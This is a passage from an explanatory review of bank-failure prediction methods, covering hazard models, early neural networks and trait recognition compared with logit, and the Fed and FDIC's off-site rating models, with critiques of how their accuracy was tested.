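The baseline *h*₀(*t*) varies with time and is the same for every bank. The second part is a fixed multiple that depends on the bank's accounts. Cox's method estimates the weights *b* without first estimating the baseline. At each failure, it compares the bank that failed with all the banks still open. If three banks remain, with multiples of 4, 1 and 1, and the first one fails, the model's probability for that outcome is 4/6. The estimated weights maximize the product of these probabilities.

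William Lane, Stephen Looney and James Wansley first applied the method to banks in 1986. They used banks that failed in 1979–83 and a matched group of survivors, and chose predictors stepwise from 21 ratios. One model predicted failures up to 12 months ahead, and the other predicted failures about 12 to 24 months ahead. Both included capital, operating costs and business loans as a share of all loans. The one-year model also included loans to deposits, while the two-year model instead included loans to assets, municipal bonds and return on equity.

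None of the model's measures of loan quality was statistically significant, probably because banks did not yet report nonperforming loans. Whalen (1991), in *A Proportional Hazards Model of Bank Failure*, described the model as slightly more accurate than the alternatives, while Cole and Wu (2010), in *Is hazard or probit more accurate in predicting financial distress?*, described it as about as accurate as discriminant analysis.

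### Whalen's model of US banks

Gary Whalen, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Cleveland, had many more failures to work with. He fitted a Cox model to accounts from the end of 1986 for 333 banks that failed in 1987 or 1988 and 1,008 randomly chosen survivors. It used six predictors, and their averages show how the multiples work:

| Predictor | Weight | Survivors | 1988 failures | Addition to the exponent |
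|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capital minus bad loans / assets | −0.1419 | 7.64% | 1.52% | 0.87 |
| Three-year change in the state's housing permits | −0.0120 | 6.09% | −39.06% | 0.54 |
| Loans / assets | 0.0242 | 50.82% | 64.41% | 0.33 |
| Overhead costs | 0.1766 | 3.34% | 4.68% | 0.24 |
| Deposits of $100,000 or more / assets | 0.0105 | 8.44% | 22.59% | 0.15 |
| Return on assets | −0.0499 | 0.59% | −2.03% | 0.13 |

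The additions sum to 2.26, and e^2.26 is about 9.5. In Whalen's model, a bank with the average accounts of the 1988 failures was therefore about 9.5 times as likely to fail at any moment as a bank with the survivors' average accounts. Its estimated chance of lasting more than 24 months was 46%, compared with over 90% for the survivors' average and 11% for the average bank that failed in 1987. These chances are too low for real banks because failures made up a quarter of his sample, a larger share than among all banks.

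Housing permits made the second-largest contribution to Whalen's model. Meyer and Pifer's pairing of banks had hidden the effect of local conditions, but Whalen could measure it because he chose his surviving banks at random. He used permits rather than measures of the oil or farm economy because the next slump might start in another industry. Texas still influenced the model, and he noted that many of the false alarms were Texas banks.

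Whalen kept the 1986 weights and applied them to later accounts. The survivors here are 1,518 banks that had not failed by October 1990:

| Accounts from the end of | Horizon | Failures missed | Survivors flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 12 months | 12.4% | 2.7% |
| 1987 | 18 months | 12.3% | 5.5% |
| 1987 | 24 months | 6.9% | 9.3% |
| 1988 | 12 months | 12.1% | 2.7% |
| 1988 | 18 months | 9.1% | 6.2% |
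| 1988 | 24 months | 7.7% | 10.5% |
| 1989 | 12 months | 12.3% | 1.8% |

The model missed fewer failures at 24 months because the cutoff was looser, as the rise in false alarms shows. Whalen had already used the banks that failed in 1988, with earlier accounts, to fit the weights, so they were not a fresh test. But the 12-month results for 1989 and 1990, when the failures were new to the model, are almost identical. He found no sign of drift over these few years.

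Two choices made Whalen's results look better than a supervisor could have expected. He used accounts for 31 December to predict failures from 1 January, although regulators might have waited 70 days for those accounts. If failures were spread evenly over the year, about a fifth happened before the accounts were available, and those banks were probably the easiest to identify. His sample also underrepresented survivors. With the 1987 accounts, the model flagged 148 banks that failed within 12 months, 190 that failed later and 41 survivors. If the 1,518 survivors in the sample represented about 13,000 banks, the model would have flagged about 350 survivors in the full population. Its precision for failure within a year would then have been about 21%, compared with 39% in the sample. Even so, about half the flagged banks would have failed by October 1990, so the list would have been very useful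 to an examiner.

The model was much better at predicting which banks would fail than when. From 1987 accounts, it had flagged 121 (73%) of the 165 banks that failed in 1989 as likely to fail by the end of 1988. Whalen reasonably counted such early warnings as successes. But he had also presented estimating the time to failure as an advantage of hazard models, and the model's timing was wrong for most of these banks.

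Whalen's model can misjudge when a bank will fail, partly because regulators decide when to close it. Whalen described insolvent Texas banks that stayed open while officials tried to sell the whole group they belonged to. The model also gives each bank a fixed multiple of a shared baseline risk, so a bank that is riskier than another at three months is also riskier at 24. The FDIC's data on growth contradict this, since slow-growing banks failed sooner and fast-growing banks failed later. Lane and colleagues could allow for such a reversal by fitting separate models for the two horizons, but Whalen's single model could not. It also assumed that each bank's accounts stayed as they were at the end of 1986.

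### One row for every year

Tyler Shumway, a finance researcher at the University of Michigan, dropped that last assumption. In *Forecasting Bankruptcy More Accurately* (Shumway 1999), published in the *Journal of Business* in 2001, he criticised the usual practice of using only each bankrupt company's accounts from the year before it failed. Its earlier accounts often looked weak too, even though the company survived those years.

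An invented example shows the effect. Of 100 companies, 80 survive for ten years and have weak accounts in 15% of those years. The other 20 last five years, have weak accounts in the final four, and then go bankrupt. That makes 200 company-years with weak accounts, 20 of which come just before a bankruptcy. The yearly risk of bankruptcy for a company with weak accounts is therefore 10%.

A researcher who uses one observation per company takes the last year of each bankrupt company and a random year of each survivor. The sample has 20 bankrupt companies with weak accounts and, on average, 12 survivors with weak accounts, so the estimated risk of bankruptcy for a company with weak accounts is 63%. Most of the error comes from oversampling failures, and the correction described above reduces the estimate to 13%. That is still about a third too high, because the sample omits the 60 earlier years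 in which the bankrupt companies had weak accounts but did not fail. This bias grows the longer companies stay weak before they fail.

Shumway's solution was to use every year of every company. He also proved that a researcher can estimate such a hazard model with an ordinary logit program. Suppose a company goes bankrupt in its third year, and the model gives it probabilities of P₁, P₂ and P₃ in the three years. The probability of this history is

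(1 − P₁) × (1 − P₂) × P₃.

If the data contain the company as three rows, with outcomes 0, 0 and 1, it adds ln(1 − P₁) + ln(1 − P₂) + ln P₃ to the logit's log-likelihood. This is the logarithm of the same product, so the same weights maximise both. A company that merges after two years has only two rows, both with outcome 0. Martin's 1977 data, with 33,627 observations on about 5,700 banks, had much the same form, although he did not describe his model in these terms.

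Each row can hold that year's accounts, the company's age and economy-wide figures such as interest rates. The rows for one company are not independent, but an ordinary logit program treats them as if they were. Ten rows for a company that never fails provide much less evidence than ten companies would. Shumway therefore divided the test statistics by the average number of years per company. With ten years each, a chi-square of 30 falls to 3, below the 3.84 needed for significance at the usual 5% level.

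When Shumway estimated the models of Altman and Zmijewski this way, half of their accounting ratios were statistically unrelated to bankruptcy. He replaced them with three measures from the stock market: the company's market value, its recent share returns, and how much its returns varied independently of the overall market. Share prices react to news before the next accounts appear, so these measures are also more current. He fitted his models to data from 1962–83 and tested them on 1984–92. The best one, which combined market measures with accounting ratios, put three-quarters of the later bankruptcies in the riskiest tenth of companies.

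### Later tests of hazard models

Shumway's best result came from changing both the method and the predictors, and later studies have tried to separate the two effects. Cole and Wu point out that in Shumway's own comparison, the hazard model did no better than a one-period logit with the same predictors. Shumway attributed this to peculiarities of his data.

Cole and Wu repeated the comparison on more than 12,000 US banks, 1,277 of which failed between 1985 and 1992. Their static model was a probit, which is similar to logit but uses the bell curve to turn scores into probabilities. The hazard model was clearly more accurate when it could use each new year's accounts and the probit could not. When both used only the accounts available on the forecast date, the probit was slightly more accurate.

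They ran the second test because a supervisor who wants to know at the end of 1989 which banks will fail in 1991 does not have the accounts for 1990. A hazard model with a one-year lag needs those accounts, so a test that supplies them uses information the supervisor would not have had. This is a new form of the fault Ohlson had found. A model fitted directly to failures two years ahead can also weight predictors differently from a one-year model, which matters for growth and capital because their effects reverse as the horizon lengthens.

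*Are hazard models superior to traditional bankruptcy prediction approaches?* (Bauer and Agarwal, 2014) was more favourable to hazard models. Among UK listed companies from 1979 to 2009, these models had better ROC curves than an accounting score and a model based on option-pricing theory. But the hazard models combined accounting and market data, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the hazard method. For small US companies, Gupta, Gregoriou and Ebrahimi, in *Empirical Comparison of Hazard Models in Predicting Bankruptcy*, found the yearly logit form of the hazard model better than Cox's, which assumes that researchers know the exact time of each failure. They also criticised most studies for using hazard models because they are popular, without explaining the choice or testing the models' assumptions.

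Accounting ratios have regained some credibility as predictors of bankruptcy. *Variable Selection and Corporate Bankruptcy Forecasts (Digest Summary)* (Houben, 2015) summarises a study that used the lasso, a regression that shrinks weak predictors' weights to zero. The lasso kept accounting ratios alongside market measures, and the ratios mattered more at longer horizons. Stanford Graduate School of Business's *Beware* describes research by Beaver, McNichols and Correia, which found that market data had stayed useful for 40 years while financial statements had become less informative. That finding is less reassuring about financial statements than the earlier study by Beaver, McNichols and Rhie, which left out companies listed on NASDAQ.

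The market measures can be calculated only for banks with publicly traded shares. At the end of 2008, about 400 US banks had such shares and almost 8,000 did not, according to Cole and Wu. For most banks, the lasting gain from Shumway's work is the way it arranges the data, with one row per bank per period containing only the figures available at the time.

Hazard models can keep a bank in the data until the quarter it disappears, but researchers who use them do not always take advantage of this. Papanikolaou (2017), in *A Dual Early Warning Model of Bank Distress*, followed 7,602 US banks by quarter from 2003 to 2009 but left out those that merged or found a buyer. He did improve on models of failure alone by treating failure and government bailout as rival outcomes. Large, complex banks were less likely to fail and more likely to be bailed out, and a model of failure alone would have counted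 the rescued banks as sound. His test on later quarters is also flawed. He fitted the weights to data up to March 2009 and reported that the model put 82% of failures in the riskiest fifth of banks from April to December, but that percentage counts all 167 failures since 2003, including those he had used to fit the model.

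## The first learning algorithms against logit, 1990 to 2003

Hazard models changed how researchers arranged their data but kept the logit's formula, a weighted sum in which a higher ratio always raises the risk or always lowers it. The FDIC's figures on growth and salaries in the 1980s contained patterns that such a formula cannot represent. Around 1990, some researchers began using methods in which the computer itself searches for patterns.

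### How a small neural network computes a score

The neural networks in these studies are sets of small logits that feed into a final one. Each small logit, called a hidden node, passes a weighted sum of the bank's ratios through an S-shaped curve. The output node does the same with the hidden nodes' results.

Here is an invented network with two hidden nodes, A and B. Its only input, *x*, is a bank's growth, measured in standard deviations from the average:

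A = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + 3*x*))
B = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 − 3*x*))
P = 1 / (1 + e^−(−4 + 5A + 5B))

| Bank's growth | *x* | A | B | Estimated chance of failure, P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very slow | −2 | 0.00 | 0.88 | 60% |
| Average | 0 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 2% |
| Very fast | 2 | 0.88 | 0.00 | 60% |

Node A responds to fast growth and node B to slow growth, so the network rates both extremes as risky. A logit with a single weight on growth can't do this. Adding a squared growth term would let it, but the researcher would have to think to include one.

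The computer finds a network's weights by trial and correction. It calculates a score for a bank whose fate is known, compares the score with the outcome, and changes each weight according to how much it contributed to the error. It repeats these steps many thousands of times. The method is called back-propagation because it calculates the weights' contributions to the error backwards, from the output to the inputs.

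A logit's likelihood has a single peak, so any sound program will find the same weights. A neural network's error can have many low points, and training may stop at one that is not the lowest. Training can also stall when the weights become very large, because the S-curve is nearly flat at its ends and the corrections to the weights become tiny.

### Neural networks and failed banks

Bell, Ribar and Verchio (1990), in *Neural Nets Versus Logistic Regression*, tested a neural network on bank closures. They worked for the accounting firm KPMG Peat Marwick, whose auditors had to judge whether a client was likely to survive the coming year. They trained the network on 102 banks that failed in 1985 and 102 survivors, in about 300,000 rounds, adjusting the size of the corrections to the weights by hand. The network took 11 ratios as inputs and began with eight hidden nodes. During training they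 switched off two that contributed little, which left six hidden nodes and 79 weights.

They compared it with a logit that used eight ratios and was fitted to the same failures and 906 survivors. The test used the next year's banks, 131 failures and 928 survivors. At a cutoff of 10%, the logit caught 91% of the failures and wrongly flagged 10% of the survivors. If the test had included all of the country's roughly 13,600 banks, with the same 10% false-alarm rate, only about 8% of the flagged banks would have been failures.

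Neither the network nor the logit was consistently better across all cutoffs, and most of the differences were two failed banks or fewer. The largest difference came at a false-alarm rate of 5%, where the network caught nine more failures than the logit. Because Bell and colleagues compared the models at every cutoff, the largest gap they found is bound to overstate one model's advantage.

They concluded that regulators' decisions to close banks did not seem to involve the complicated patterns that networks are good at finding. Their choice of inputs makes this hard to judge. Eight of the network's 11 ratios were the ones that had worked best in the logit, and none of the 28 candidates measured growth, the predictor whose effect the FDIC had seen reverse. They had also limited the logit to ratios that differed significantly between failed and surviving banks in both years, including the test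 year. This leakage probably made both models look a little better than they were.

The best-known early study is Tam and Kiang's *Managerial applications of neural networks* (1992), which used Texas banks that failed between 1985 and 1987. Tam and Kiang compared a neural network with a linear discriminant function, a logit, nearest neighbours and ID3. Nearest neighbours classifies a bank by what happened to the most similar banks in the past data. ID3 builds a decision tree, much as the FDIC's researchers later did by hand. Tam and Kiang judged the network promising for its accuracy, adaptability and robustness, but they also discussed its limits as a general tool.

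Every failure came from one state during one property and oil slump, so the network could not score well merely by identifying Texas banks. But the study could not show whether the network would work in another region or a different kind of crisis. The sample was also small and balanced between failures and survivors, so it had the weaknesses of the early paired samples.

A later note in the same journal, *The Unpredictability of Standard Back Propagation Neural Networks in Classification Applications*, extended Tam and Kiang's work and warned managers about the weakness of the standard training method. The wider evidence was also less favourable to networks than it first appeared. Adya (1998) reviewed 48 studies of networks in business forecasting from 1988 to 1994. The eleven soundest studies compared the network properly with alternatives and built it well, and seven of them favoured networks.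 Another eleven made a proper comparison and reported positive results despite flaws in the network. Together, 18 of the 22 studies favoured networks, but the second group was favourable by definition.

### Trait recognition

Trait recognition is a different way to search for patterns. Geophysicists devised it in the 1960s to locate oil, and others used it to find uranium and identify earthquake-prone areas. James Kolari, a finance professor at Texas A&M University, and his colleagues adapted it to banks.

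The method first divides each ratio into low, middle and high ranges, usually with cutoffs one standard deviation below and above the average. A trait is a combination of ranges for one, two or three ratios, such as middling profits together with low capital. The program lists every trait of every bank and keeps those that are common in one group and rare in the other. In one of Kolari's models, an "unsafe" trait had to appear in at least 75% of the failed banks and at most 40% of the survivors, and a "safe" trait in at least 80% of the survivors and at most 30% of the failures.

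Each bank then gets a vote for every safe or unsafe trait it has. The researcher plots safe votes against unsafe votes on a grid and labels each cell by whichever group of banks is more common there. If a new bank lands in an empty cell, it is classified by whichever kind of vote it has more of. CityTrust, a bank with $2.2 billion of assets that failed in 1991, had 35 unsafe votes and no safe ones.

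Trait recognition handles combinations of ratios better than the usual practice of multiplying two ratios together. A bank with a return on assets of 1.5% and capital of 4% has the same product as a bank with a return of 0.6% and capital of 10%. The first may be taking large risks with little capital to absorb losses, while the second is less profitable but better protected. Trait recognition distinguishes the two, and unlike a neural network, it also gives examiners a list of what is unusual about each bank.

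The method's weakness is that it considers so many traits that some will pass its test by chance. With 28 measures, there are 209,664 ways to combine ranges of three of them. Suppose a trait is unrelated to failure and half of all banks have it. In a sample of 25 failures and 25 survivors, it would still have about a 1 in 640 chance of passing the test for an unsafe trait. If a tenth of the three-way traits were that common, about 33 would pass by chance, and the model had 36 unsafe traits. This estimate is rough, because traits overlap and the program discards duplicates, but it shows that a good fit to the sample is weak evidence that the traits predict failure.

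### Large banks, 1989 to 1992

That model comes from Kolari, Glennon and colleagues (2000), in *Predicting Large U.S. Commercial Bank Failures*, a working paper of the OCC. They took 50 banks with more than $250 million of assets that failed between 1989 and 1992, and paired each with a survivor of similar size in the same area. They ranked the pairs by size and used alternate pairs to fit the models and to test them:

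| Model | Horizon | Fitted: failures caught (of 25) | Fitted: survivors flagged (of 25) | Held out: failures caught (of 25) | Held out: survivors flagged (of 25) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 1 year | 25 | 0 | 14 | 4 |
| Trait recognition | 1 year | 25 | 0 | 23 | 8 |
| Logit | 2 years | 25 | 2 | 11 | 6 |
| Trait recognition | 2 years | 25 | 0 | 17 | 7 |

Trait recognition's fitted results are almost meaningless because, as Kolari and colleagues explain, a researcher can normally get a perfect score by rerunning the program with different percentage limits until no cell of the grid contains both failed and surviving banks.

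On the held-out banks, trait recognition caught more failures than the logit in every comparison, including separate tests on the 30 and 20 largest banks. The paper also stated that this did not come from flagging more survivors, but its own counts show more false alarms for trait recognition in five of the six tests. If 0.5% of banks failed, the one-year error rates would give the trait model a precision of 1.4% and the logit 1.7%.

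The logit predicted failures better than chance, though they concluded otherwise because it missed 11 of 25. It flagged only 18 of the 50 banks and caught 14 failures, while a random choice of 18 would have caught nine on average.

The logit was also a weak example of its kind. No predictor met the usual significance level for entering the model, so the researchers loosened it to 30%, at which about eight of 28 useless predictors would be expected to qualify. With so many predictors and so few banks, a weighted sum could perfectly separate the failures from the survivors in the fitting sample. When that happens, scaling up all the weights always raises the likelihood, so the fitting never settles on a best set. Most of their logits failed this way, and they used the weights from the last round before the program stopped.

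Those weights are implausible. In the one-year model, an extra percentage point of capital divided a bank's odds of failure by more than 100 million. Nearly all the estimated probabilities for the held-out banks were therefore close to 0 or 1, so moving the cutoff could catch few additional failures. Any method with too many predictors for its data is unreliable, but Kolari and colleagues took the extreme probabilities as a sign that logit was unreliable for large banks.

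The failed banks in the test half were also not fully independent of those in the fitting half. MBank and First City were Texas banking groups whose subsidiaries failed together, MBank's in March 1989 and First City's in late 1992. Eight of those subsidiaries were in the fitting half and nine in the test half. One predictor was the parent company's total assets, which is the same for every bank in a group, so a model could have identified some of the failures in the test half by the size of their parent. Keeping all the banks of a group in the same half would be safer.

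### The Chicago test

Jagtiani and colleagues, who included Kolari, gave trait recognition a harder test in 2003. They compared it with the two logits described earlier, on the same task of predicting which banks' capital would fall below 5.5% of assets within a year:

| Model | 1989, fitted: shortfalls caught (of 26) | 1989, fitted: sound banks flagged (of 451) | 1990, held out: shortfalls caught (of 38) | 1990, held out: sound banks flagged (of 461) |
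|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit, 2 predictors | 14 | 111 | 30 | 92 |
| Logit, 16 predictors chosen from 42 | 13 | 44 | 9 | 55 |
| Trait recognition, 42 measures | 24 | 0 | 20 | 95 |

Trait recognition was nearly perfect on the 1989 data, and the small logit looked the weakest of the three. In 1990 the small logit was the best, catching ten more of the 38 shortfalls than trait recognition did, with about as many false alarms.

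The larger logit caught few of the banks that ran short of capital, partly because its stricter cutoff flagged fewer banks overall. But when Jagtiani and colleagues compared the models across all cutoffs, the order was the same, with the small logit generally ahead of trait recognition and trait recognition ahead of the larger logit. One of the larger logit's weights implied that, other things being equal, a bank with more bad business loans was less likely to run short of capital.

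The small logit is simple enough to write out:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = 3.56 − 94.91 × (capital ratio) − 8.82 × (latest change in the ratio).

The rule flagged a bank when P was above 8%. For a bank whose capital ratio had not changed over the past year, this meant capital below 6.3% of assets, so the rule was roughly equivalent to flagging any bank within 0.8 percentage points of the minimum.

This works because capital ratios move slowly, as the Chicago researchers acknowledge. They excluded banks already below 5.5%, so the model was not just identifying existing shortfalls, but last year's capital is still an unusually good predictor of this year's. Capital is a weaker guide to failure three years ahead, and Thomson had found that banks with more capital were more likely to fail at that horizon. The two-predictor model also does not show why a bank is in trouble. Jagtiani and colleagues suggested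 using logit to choose the banks and trait recognition to suggest questions for the examiners. This is sensible in principle, but the 89 safe and 80 unsafe traits in their model came from the same 26 shortfalls, and many may have been coincidences.

### How much a few banks can prove

In both studies, trait recognition beat a logit with too many predictors, although their conclusions seem to contradict each other. Only the Chicago study also tried a small logit, which did best. Kolari and colleagues might have found the same if they had tested one, although they were predicting closure rather than a capital shortfall. The Chicago test was also closer to a supervisor's task, because it used a later year and a realistic share of sound banks.

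When two models score the same banks, only the banks that one classifies correctly and the other misclassifies help to show whether the margin between them could be luck. If the models are equally good, each of these disagreements is like a coin toss.

In the one-year test on large banks, trait recognition caught nine failures that the logit missed, and the logit caught none that trait recognition missed. Five of those nine banks were subsidiaries of First City, so counting each banking group once reduces the split to five to zero. If the two models were equally likely to catch each of these failures, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance 1 time in 16, compared with 1 in 256 for nine to zero.

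The false alarms weaken the case for trait recognition further, since it flagged four more survivors than the logit did. Of the 50 banks, it classified 40 correctly and the logit 35. Even if the models disagreed about as few banks as possible, the assumption most favourable to trait recognition, it was right about nine of those banks and the logit about four. Thirteen coin tosses produce a split at least that uneven about 27% of the time.

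The ten-bank gap in the Chicago test is less likely to be luck. Chance would produce a gap that large between 0.2% and 8% of the time, depending on how often the two models disagreed, which can't be worked out from the totals. But the test covers only one recession year, so it can't show how either model would do in calmer times.

Reliable comparisons need many more failures. Suppose one model really catches 80% of failures and another catches 70% at the same rate of false alarms, and they disagree about a fifth of the failures. A researcher would need about 150 failures to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level, and more if many of the banks belonged to the same banking groups. Kolari and colleagues tested their models on 25 failures, Jagtiani and colleagues on 38 shortfalls, and Bell and colleagues on 131 failures.

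## Ratings models at the agencies and the crisis of 2007 to 2010

The shortage of bank failures made it hard to compare methods for predicting them, but supervisors could avoid this problem by predicting examiners' ratings instead. In the 1990s the federal agencies began replacing their screens with statistical models that did this, and the crisis that began in 2007 was the models' first severe test.

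### SEER, SCOR and Canary

The Fed's screen of the 1980s ranked each bank against others of similar size on four ratios and added the ranks with equal weights. The Federal Reserve (1995) later criticized the screen because nobody had tested whether these were the best ratios or deserved equal weights, and because, like the New York score, it could not detect a decline shared by all the banks it compared.

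In 1993 the Fed replaced the screen with a system first called FIMS and later SEER (System to Estimate Examination Ratings). It has two parts, a rating model and a failure model. The FDIC followed in 1998 with SCOR (Statistical CAMELS Off-site Rating), and the OCC introduced a set of tools called Canary in 2000.

| Model | What it estimates | Inputs | How it is fitted | Cutoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
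| SEER rating model | The rating examiners would give now | Measures of bad loans, capital, earnings and securities, plus the bank's previous ratings | Refitted every quarter to the latest two quarters | 2.5 in the Fed's tests |
| SEER failure model | Chance of failing, or of nearly running out of capital, within two years | Nine ratios, including four for bad loans and one for deposits of $100,000 or more | At first refitted every quarter, later fixed on data from 1985–91 | None; it ranks the banks |
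| SCOR | Chance that a bank rated 1 or 2 will get a 3 or worse at its next examination | Twelve ratios, all shares of assets | Refitted every quarter to the past year's ratings and the accounts of a year earlier | 35% |
| Canary | Several risks, including return on assets over the next three years | Accounts, interest rates, wages, unemployment and other economic data | Separate models of return on assets for 11 groups of banks | Benchmarks for single ratios |

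The Fed and the FDIC both estimated ratings with an ordered logit, a form of logit for outcomes that run from better to worse. The model gives each bank a weighted sum of its ratios, S, and estimates four thresholds, *a*₁ to *a*₄, which are the same for every bank. The probability of a rating of *k* or better is

P(rating ≤ *k*) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a*ₖ − S)).

Collier, Forbush and colleagues (2003), in *The SCOR System of Off-Site Monitoring*, gave the example of a hypothetical bank with these probabilities:

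| Rating | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 3.2% | 55.0% | 36.5% | 4.9% | 0.4% |

The last three probabilities add up to a 41.8% chance of a downgrade, so SCOR would flag the bank. Its estimated rating is 2.44, the average of the five ratings weighted by their probabilities. If more bad loans raised S by 1, the odds of a downgrade would be multiplied by e, and the probability would rise from 42% to 66%.

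SCOR also shows which ratios are responsible for a poor score, which was hard to work out from CAEL's complicated weights. It compares the bank with a typical bank rated 2, built from the median of each ratio. The gap in S between the two is a sum of terms, one for each ratio, so each ratio's share of the gap can be calculated. For the hypothetical bank, low income accounted for 29% of the gap and loans that had stopped accruing interest for 28%. Capital accounted for −7%, because the bank had more of it than the typical bank.

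The Fed used a bank's previous rating as a predictor because examiners repeat that rating more than two-thirds of the time. The FDIC left it out because its examiners distrusted a model that relied on ratings seldom changing. In tests, the model without the previous rating also predicted downgrades slightly better, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The FDIC chose the 35% cutoff to keep the number of reviews within what its staff could handle. It began with 30%, then raised the cutoff when the weakening economy of 2001 produced too many flags. By the rule *c* / (*c* + *m*), a 35% cutoff is best only if missing a downgrade is less than twice as bad as doing an unnecessary review. That ratio seems too low, since the review is a desk exercise by one case manager. Raising the cutoff also made the system less sensitive as conditions were getting worse. Collier and colleagues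 did point out, however, that case managers who see too many false alarms stop taking the reviews seriously.

### Why SEER's record looks so much better than SCOR's

The Fed tested SEER's rating model on ten quarters from late 1989 to early 1992, each time using weights fitted to earlier quarters. Of the 262 banks that failed in the quarter after the accounts used, the model rated 97.7% at 5 and none at 1 or 2. By contrast, Jagtiani and colleagues reported that SCOR missed about two-thirds of the banks that examiners downgraded, and that about two-thirds of the banks it flagged were not downgraded. SCOR's results were worse in the yearly counts that Collier and colleagues published for 1993 to 2002, when it missed 84% of downgrades and 75% of its flags were wrong.

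SEER's 97.7% comes from a far easier task. Banks that close to failure are easy to identify, and even the Fed's old screen rated 89% of the 262 at 4 or 5. SCOR had to find banks that examiners had recently judged sound and would soon judge unsound. When the Fed set SEER that task, it missed 58.8% of the downgrades:

| Test | Banks downgraded | Downgrades caught | Other banks flagged | Precision |
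|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEER, 1989–92 | 9.2% | 41% | 2.7% | 61% |
| The Fed's old screen, 1989–92 | 9.2% | 55% | 11.1% | 34% |
| SCOR, accounts from 1990–91 | 10.8% | 55% | 9.6% | 41% |
| SCOR, accounts from 1993–2002 | 2.8% | 16% | 1.4% | 25% |

(The Fed's article gives 55.5% as the share of downgrades that the old screen missed, but its counts make that the share caught.)

In the recession years SEER and SCOR look broadly comparable. SEER caught fewer downgrades and raised fewer false alarms, partly because a good previous rating improves a bank's estimated rating. SEER's test was also easier, because the Fed compared each estimate with a rating based on accounts for the same date, whereas the SCOR results are for examinations four to six months after the accounts.

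SCOR declined after 1993 for two reasons. Downgrades became much rarer, so few banks reached the 35% probability at which the model flagged them. The remaining downgrades were also harder to predict from banks' accounts. Collier and colleagues explain that in good times, examiners often lower a rating because they find careless lending or weak internal controls that have not yet led to losses. Even so, a bank flagged by SCOR in those years was nearly nine times as likely to be downgraded as the average bank.

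The Federal Reserve gave SEER's failure model a harder test than the 262 dying banks, using it to predict failures over two years from accounts at the end of each year from 1986 to 1990. When the model flagged 5% of the survivors, it missed 20% of the failures, and when it flagged 10%, it missed 9%. Those are strong results, but failures became rare in the next few years. Only 54 of about 11,000 banks failed in 1993 and 1994 combined, so if the model had flagged 5% of the survivors and missed 20% of the failures, only about 7% of the flagged banks would have failed.

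### How quickly a rating goes out of date

Rebel Cole and Jeffery Gunther, who had helped write the Fed's account of SEER, tested whether examiners' ratings predict failure better than a model using public accounts. In *A CAMEL Rating's Shelf Life* (1995), they fitted a probit with seven ratios to failures from 1986 to early 1988. They then applied the model to accounts for the end of 1987 and compared its ranking of 9,880 banks with the ranking implied by the banks' latest ratings. They averaged the five component ratings to separate banks with the same overall rating.

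The table shows how many of the failures from April 1988 to March 1990 were among the 10% of banks that each method ranked as riskiest:

| Date of the accounts behind the latest rating | Banks | Failures caught by ratings | Failures caught by the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fourth quarter of 1987 | 2,254 | 89% | 87% |
| Third or fourth quarter of 1987 | 4,529 | 88% | 87% |
| Second to fourth quarter of 1987 | 6,358 | 78% | 85% |
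| Any quarter of 1987 | 7,872 | 73% | 86% |
| Any date | 9,880 | 74% | 88% |
| 1986 or earlier only | 2,008 | 59% | 95% |

The ratings predicted failures as well as the model did while they were no more than two quarters old, and less well after that. The final version of the study appeared in 1998 as *Predicting Bank Failures* in the *Journal of Financial Services Research*.

Age may not be the only reason for the drop. Regulators tended to wait longest to re-examine the banks they thought soundest, so the oldest ratings were probably mostly 1s and 2s, which do little to distinguish one bank from another. The near-tie on fresh ratings also understates what examiners contribute, because the accounts used by the model include corrections that examiners required. The comparison comes from a period when many banks had gone years without an examination. If examiners visit every bank once a year,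 the average rating is about six months old, close to the age at which the model began to outperform the ratings.

### Corrected accounts and local economies

Those corrections also probably leak information into tests on past data, because banks almost always revise the Call Report filed just before an examination. Collier and colleagues chose the four-to-six-month horizon partly to limit this. The Fed's test of SEER was more exposed because it used accounts for the same date as the rating.

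Jeffery Gunther and Robert Moore's *Early warning models in real time* (2000) evaluated models on banks' accounts as first published and again on the revised versions. According to Jagtiani and colleagues, the revisions had no substantial effect on how well the models predicted downgrades, which is reassuring about the published accuracy figures, including SEER's.

The reassurance applies to the typical bank, however. Gunther and Moore, in *Financial Statements and Reality*, found direct evidence that examinations uncover financial problems missing from banks' own accounts. Two of the most spectacular failures of the period, BestBank and the First National Bank of Keystone, had badly misstated their condition, and both received extremely good SCOR ratings. A model that gets its information only from the bank cannot detect consistently false reporting. Examiners discovered the fraud in each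 case.

Adding data on local economies did little to improve the models, though supervisors had also hoped it would give earlier warning. The Fed tried state unemployment, income and housing permits in SEER. These had considerable explanatory power by themselves, but they did not significantly improve the estimates once the model included each bank's own accounts. FDIC researchers later found that state economic data were statistically significant in models of failure but did not improve the forecasts.

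This seems to conflict with Whalen's 1991 hazard model, in which housing permits made the second-largest contribution. But a predictor can contribute a lot to a score and still be replaceable. If a local slump has already shown up in late loan payments, a model that includes late payments has most of the information. State-level data may also be too broad, since a small bank lends in a few counties. Anyone adding economic data to a model should compare its forecasts with and without the data, because a significant weight does not show that the data improve the forecasts.

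### A model fixed on old failures

The Fed meant to refit SEER's failure model every quarter to the failures of the previous two years. By the mid-1990s there were too few failures to do this, so it fitted the model once to pooled data from 1985 to 1991 and kept its weights fixed. King and colleagues explain that fixed weights have an advantage, because any rise in a bank's estimated risk must come from a change in its accounts. But a fixed model cannot adjust to new kinds of risk.

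Refitting a model can change a bank's rating even when its accounts stay the same. The median bank's SCOR rating worsened from 1.52 in 1998 to 1.71 at the end of 2001. To find out why, Collier and colleagues applied the 1998 weights to the 2001 accounts and the 2001 weights to the 1998 accounts. About half of the change came from the banks' ratios and half from the weights, which had moved because examiners were giving poorer ratings to banks with the same figures. A refitted model therefore follows changes in examiners' standards as well as in banks, with a delay of up to a year.

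King and colleagues warned in 2005 that the older models might no longer describe how banks fail. Since 1990, Congress had let banks branch across state lines and move into insurance and securities, and had given uninsured depositors more reason to avoid weak banks. Banks had also gained new sources of borrowed money, especially the Federal Home Loan Banks, government-sponsored lenders that had previously served mainly savings institutions. The researchers compared banks that failed in 1984–94 with those that failed in 1995–2003. The table gives the average gap between failing banks and other banks six quarters before failure:

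| | Failures of 1984–94 | Failures of 1995–2003 |
|---|---|---|
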